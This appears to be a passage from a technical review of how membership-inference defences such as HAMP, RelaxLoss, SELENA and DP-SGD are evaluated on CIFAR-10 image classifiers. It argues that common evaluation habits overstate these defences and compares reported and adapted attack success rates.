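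All of their attacks used the model's outputs, and LiRA was not among them. Testing only output-based attacks is a serious omission for anyone who wants to publish the weights, because the frozen layers are unchanged from ordinary training. Features that are similar on average can still contain traces of particular records, and an attacker could look for those traces in the gradients of the frozen layers. The experiments plausibly explain where most of the visible difference arises, but they don't show that the early layers are safe to release.

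### How weak tests make defences look better

Aerni and colleagues attribute the good results reported for many defences to three evaluation flaws: averaging over all records, using attacks that don't fit the defence, and comparing with badly tuned DP-SGD. An attacker with the weights makes each problem worse.

They illustrate the first with a deliberately absurd defence that publishes only whether one particular person was in the training set. This fully reveals her membership, but in a test with 10,000 members, an attacker who knows the defence exposes her finds at most one more of them than by guessing. Adding more people to the test makes the defence look even better. Reporting the TPR at a low FPR doesn't solve this if the test averages over everyone.

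Each defence should be tested on the records it leaves most exposed, which differ from one defence to another. Mislabelled pictures work well for testing RelaxLoss, but self-supervised learning mostly ignores labels, so Aerni and colleagues tested it with pictures unlike anything in CIFAR-10. The table shows how much the results changed when they used suitable records and, for HAMP and self-supervised learning, a better attack. Every figure is for CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%.

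| Defence | Exposed records used | LiRA on ordinary records (%) | Adapted test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on synthetic pictures | Mislabelled | 1.3 | 72.2 |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | Unfamiliar pictures | 2.0 | 65.0 |
| HAMP | Mislabelled | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| RelaxLoss | Mislabelled | 2.2 | 74.1 |
| SELENA | Mislabelled, with duplicates | 6.8 | 52.7 |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | Worst of three kinds | 0.7 | 2.7 |

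In the usual test, the student trained on synthetic pictures looked safer than every other defence except DP-SGD, but it was second worst in the adapted test. SELENA looked worst in the usual test but did better than three of the others in the adapted one. A hospital that relied on the usual test could easily choose the wrong defence.

Chen and Pattabiraman tested their defence, HAMP, carefully, but with an attack poorly suited to it. They gave their attackers full knowledge of the method and applied both its training step and its output step to LiRA's reference models. They also tested an attacker who plants mislabelled copies of a record in the training data to make the original easier to detect. This attack found 52% of members without a defence and 0.34% with HAMP. But LiRA relies on the model's confidence in its prediction, which HAMP's output step replaces with confidence scores from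 a different input. Aerni and colleagues instead used a label-only attack, which judged membership by whether the model correctly labelled 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. On ordinary records, this found almost three times as many members as LiRA did. An attacker with the weights doesn't need this workaround, because they can run the model without the output step and read its original confidence scores.

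The third habit, using a weak version of DP-SGD as the baseline, makes the alternatives look better than they are. None of the five defences' original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the low-noise models that Aerni and colleagues trained were well above that.

Chen and Pattabiraman tried low-noise DP-SGD on the shopping records and still preferred HAMP. With loose clipping and no noise, test accuracy fell by less than a point and the best attack found 3.9% of members. With tight clipping and no noise, the attack found only 0.67%, but accuracy fell by 8.2 points. With HAMP, it found 0.40% and accuracy did not fall. The two groups disagree partly because they used different data and partly because Aerni and colleagues used a much-improved version of DP-SGD and tested it on planted records. Chen and Pattabiraman's 0.40% also includes the effect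 of HAMP's output step, so the fairer figure against someone with the weights is 1.86%, which is still lower than the 3.9% for loosely clipped DP-SGD.

Later studies have fixed some of these problems. Peng and colleagues let their attackers pass images through Diffence when training attack classifiers, and they found that HAMP and RelaxLoss depend heavily on their settings. With settings that kept ResNet-18's accuracy close to an undefended network's, HAMP lowered the best attack's accuracy only from 77.7% to 76.1%. But they ran LiRA on just one dataset, because it needs more than 100 reference models for each defence. They averaged those results over all the records too.
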